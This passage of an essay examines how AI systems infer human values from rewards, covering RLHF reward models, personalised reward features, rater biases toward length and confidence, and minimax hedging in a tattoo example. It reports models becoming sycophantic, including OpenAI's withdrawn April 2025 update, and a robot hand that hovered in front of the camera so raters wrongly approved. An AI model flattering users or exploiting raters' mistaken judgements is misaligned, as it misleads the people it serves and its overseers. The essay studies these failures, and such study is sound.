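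The reward function can also contain errors. Byrnes thinks that the brain generalises before it sends the signal, so the thought of a nearby spider can feel bad even when the spider is out of sight. This is useful if the spider is loose, but he says that someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside will stay anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. If Ben's dread of needles is like this, it could be groundless and still come from a real negative reward in his brain, so finding the 6 there would not show that he is right to avoid the tattoo.

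One response is to look for values in what the brain learns from its rewards. De Font-Reaulx points out that choices usually reflect the brain's learned estimate of how good things are, not the reward itself. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she expects it to keep her well, an observer would be wrong to conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, similarly identifies human values with mental representations of this learned estimate, which is called the brain's value function.

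This is closer to what people usually mean by their values, since it can include books and particular friends as well as food. But people also learn to fear harmless things. If Ben learned to dread needles this way, the dread is as much a part of his value function as his love of his friends.

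## What each error costs when a machine acts on the result

When a machine acts on the reward function alone, anything that went into the planner no longer restrains it.

The sorting can wrongly drop a shared value as a bias, as when the helper ignores the pain of the needle, or wrongly keep a shared bias as a value, as when the helper respects a groundless dread. In the tattoo example, neither error leaves Ben or Cleo worse off by more than 5.

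These losses are small because the helper has only two options. Suppose it finds a more elaborate tattoo that is worth 8 to Ben apart from the pain, but hurts five times as much. A machine that ignores pain will choose it, because 8 is more than 7. If the pain matters, the new tattoo is worth 8 − 30 = −22 to Ben, which is 24 less than the transfer. A machine that keeps a groundless dread can also find new ways to act on it, such as helping Ben avoid every blood test. Either error tends to cause larger losses as the machine gets better at searching.

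The invariance criterion drops shared values. Current methods for training AI systems mostly risk keeping shared biases.

### A reward model for each person

In RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Most reward models assume that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores 1 higher than its rival wins about 73% of the time. This formula is the whole planner. It allows for noise but not for systematic error, so whatever raters consistently favour goes into r, whether or not they are right to favour it.

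Using one r for everybody has another drawback. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the first leaves nearly half of them dissatisfied. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h a separate reward function built from shared parts:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

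Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Each φ is a feature of the answer that the model measures the same way for everyone, and each w is how much person h likes or dislikes that feature.

The model learns the features from raters' choices. The researchers take an ordinary language model and replace its final layer with d outputs, one per feature. They then train it on many comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous number for the rater, adjusting the features and all the raters' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only that person's d weights. This is logistic regression, a standard problem in which any local optimum is also a global one, so a few comparisons can be enough.

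To test this, Barreto and colleagues invented users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to find useful features on its own from about 61,000 comparisons. Given ten choices by a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two large language models given the same ten choices did no better than chance.

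Personalising a reward model's weights doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. Suppose the model has learned two features, accuracy and a confident tone. Ana's weights are 3 for accuracy and 1 for tone, and Ben's are 1 and 1. A correct but hesitant answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for tone, while a wrong but confident answer scores 0 and 2. Ana's reward is 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one. Ben's rewards are 1 and 2, so the machine gives him the wrong answer. If their liking for confidence is a shared bias, Ben would have been better off with the correct answer.

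The invariance criterion does worse here. The average weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for tone. Subtracting them removes the bias but also leaves Ben with a weight of −1 for accuracy, so the machine will look for wrong answers to give him.

More data won't remove a shared bias either. Barreto and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks as the number of raters grows. But a model that predicts everyone's choices perfectly still reproduces any bias they share. In a second experiment, the researchers used existing reward models as the raters and discarded every example on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. That makes sense for testing personalisation, but it removes the cases where a shared bias would be easiest to notice.

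### What is in the shared part

Several related methods also build personal rewards from shared components. *LoRe* (2025) gives each user a weighted average of a few shared reward functions. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model with one matrix shared by all users and a small matrix for each user.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the two parts by writing each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, which is the equation Rᵢ = S + Dᵢ again. It applies this method to two large collections of ratings from real people. On Community Alignment, setting every personal deviation to zero changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user worked about as well for another user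 chosen at random.

Applying the invariance criterion to these ratings would discard the only part shown to have predictive value. The researchers leave open the possibility that people have individual preferences. Their method recovered strong personal differences planted in artificial data, but it could have missed weaker ones, and PRISM has little data on each user.

The shared part looks like a mixture. On Community Alignment, it was slightly aligned with helpfulness, confidence, fluency, diversity and formatting, even after the researchers removed what it had in common with the reward model they started from. People are presumably right to want helpfulness, but confidence could be either a virtue or a distraction. The strength of these alignments also depended on which language model had written the examples that defined each concept.

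Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the public code for LoRe that made a formatting difference the main preference the reward model attributed to everybody. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could therefore pick the preferred answer by the absence of brackets, and it was right about 98% of the time. After the researchers fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%.

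### Length, confidence and flattery

Real raters have shared tendencies that are harder to classify than a bug. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 people. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. They preferred answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain ones almost as often. The researchers then trained two language models on these judgements using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that builds the reward into the model instead of learning it separately. The smaller model's answers grew from about 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385, and the larger model's from 310 to 378.

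This preference for longer answers isn't universal. On Community Alignment, choosing the answer with more words predicted the winner only 50.8% of the time, although that figure includes pairs of nearly equal length. Longer answers are also sometimes better, so the 73% isn't all bias.

Ferrara and colleagues try to separate the bias by giving each rater a number for how much they favour long answers regardless of quality. They prove that the judgements determine the differences between raters' numbers but not the average. The average can move between the raters' biases and the reward for length without changing any judgement, just as the 6 could in the tattoo example. They call the choice of average "a normative decision". By default, they choose the average that keeps the model's tendency to favour long answers the same as before it was trained on the comparisons, and this removed about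 half of the extra length.

Flattery raises the same question. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives and trusted the flattering system more. This preference seems to have a limit, since ratings in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rose from critical answers to neutral or supportive ones, then fell when the answers became openly flattering.

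Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with versions told to flatter or to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect and satisfaction than all the others, but didn't significantly prefer the flattering versions to the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the assistant did it. Either would lower the ratings, though wanting to be treated politely is a reasonable value and wanting to hear that you're right is closer to a bias.

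OpenAI made a mistake of this sort in April 2025, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The model became excessively flattering, and the company withdrew the update. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought several changes had probably combined to produce the problem, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

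Raters aren't responsible for all of a reward model's errors either, because some of the preferences it learns reflect neither people's values nor their biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Yet reward models disagreed with most people on more than half of the rewritten pairs that tested jargon.

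Some ratings may not express a stable preference. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a data set about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*).

Subtracting anything that looks like a bias can also do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Qualifications take up space, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the penalty probably strengthened the incentive to drop them. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had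 removed the bias without moving it elsewhere or discarding something useful.

### Raters who misjudge what they saw

Some shared errors come from false beliefs, and these are easier to correct if we know what the beliefs are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. An observer will conclude that people want the hand to hover unless the observer takes this belief into account and credits the approval to grasping.

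In Lang and Forré's model, a rating is the sum of the features a person believes are present, each weighted by how much the person likes it. Suppose raters give 10 to an answer they believe is both confident and correct, and 0 to one they believe is neither. If they assume that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong, an observer can infer from their ratings only that the two features are worth 10 together. The ratings would be the same whether the raters valued only correctness or only confidence. To separate the two values, the observer needs at least one case in which the raters believe an answer has one feature without the other, such as a confident answer that they know is wrong.

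Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition, but they assume that the observer knows the raters' beliefs or has a model flexible enough to include them. This is a strong assumption, and they haven't tested the method on real raters. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found in a human study that people's beliefs about the machine's abilities also significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Somebody who expects a robot to stumble might prefer a long safe route to a short one along a cliff, even if they have no general preference for long routes.

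### Hedging between the two accounts

If the helper can't tell whether the 6 is a value or a quirk, it could try to limit the damage from a wrong guess. A standard way to do this is the minimax regret rule. For each action, the helper works out how much worse that action would be than the best alternative under each account, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| | Loss if the pain matters | Loss if the 6 is a quirk | Largest loss |
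|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets the tattoo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben gets the transfer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo gets the tattoo | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cleo gets the transfer | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ana should get the tattoo under both accounts. The rule gives Cleo the transfer, but it gives Ben the tattoo he would have turned down.

The rule does this because it effectively counts half of the pain, which is enough to deter Cleo from getting the tattoo but not enough to deter Ben. A cautious helper will therefore hurt people against their will whenever the painful option would benefit them enough apart from the pain.

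Using probabilities instead doesn't guarantee protection either. If the helper thinks there is a probability q that the pain matters, Ben's expected loss is q from the tattoo and 5(1 − q) from the transfer. The helper respects his refusal only if q is greater than 5/6. For Cleo, q only has to be greater than 1/3.

Hedging also depends on which accounts the helper considers. Everyone's choices also fit an account in which people get 6 worth of enjoyment from the needle but have a quirk that hides it. On that account the tattoo is worth 10 to Cleo, so giving her the transfer would lose 8. If the helper adds this account, the largest loss from the transfer rises to 8 while the largest loss from the tattoo stays at 4, so the rule now gives Cleo the tattoo too. We should exclude the account as absurd, but that requires another normative assumption.

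The calculation also assumes that a loss of 1 means the same thing under both accounts. Since rescaling a reward function doesn't change the preferences it represents, we could divide all the numbers by 10 in the account where the 6 is a quirk. Giving Ben the transfer would then lose at most 0.5, and the rule would protect him. We have a good reason not to rescale in this example, because the two accounts assign the same value to everything except the pain. Accounts that differ on more than one thing may have no such common measure. We could rescale each account so that its best and worst options are 1 apart, but with only two options, every possible mistake would then lose exactly 1, and the rule couldn't choose for either Ben or Cleo.

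### Copying people and asking them

The helper could avoid the split by doing what people do, giving Ana the tattoo and Ben and Cleo the transfer. Copying people preserves both their shared values and their shared errors, so nobody loses anything if the pain matters, but Ben and Cleo miss out if it doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of copying behavior, such as wanting a machine that can outperform people or cope with unfamiliar situations. If somebody invents a new kind of needle, a machine that copies Ben has no example of him refusing it, and the machine will never be better than Ben at finding things he likes.

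But pursuing a reward often exaggerates people's errors, whereas copying doesn't. Before applying DPO, Ferrara and colleagues trained their models to imitate the answers that most raters had chosen. This produced the 289-token answers, and pursuing the reward with DPO then made them a third longer.

RLHF usually combines maximising reward with copying by penalising the model for straying from a starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an amount c of the reward for some feature comes from a bias, leaving it in multiplies the odds of an answer with that feature by e^(c/β). With c = 1, the odds rise about 2.7 times when β is 1 and about 55 times when β is 0.25. A larger β keeps the model closer to copying, so mistaking a bias for a value matters less.

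The helper could also ask before it acts. Unlike copying, asking lets Ben turn down a needle that nobody has used before. If he refuses out of groundless dread, he still loses the benefit, but a mistake about his values can't lead the helper to override him.

However, what people appear to value depends on how it is measured. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants gave the accuracy-first assistant the worst ratings. Perhaps people overstate in surveys how much they value truth, or perhaps they do value it but find it unpleasant in the moment. A designer who trains on the survey answers and one who trains on the ratings will build different assistants.

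It also matters who decides when to ask. A helper that hedges as described above expects to lose at most 1 by giving Ben the tattoo. If it expects to lose more than 1 by interrupting him, it will give him the tattoo without asking. A fixed rule of asking before doing anything painful would protect him, but whoever writes that rule has already decided that pain matters.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would accept decisions of this kind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that learned rewards suit only narrow tasks, and that a general assistant should instead follow standards for its role that the people it affects have agreed on. A good tattoo artist gets the customer's consent without first deciding whether the customer's fear is rational. The people negotiating such standards may share a bias and write it into the rules, but others can read and dispute a written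 rule more easily than a weight inside a reward model.
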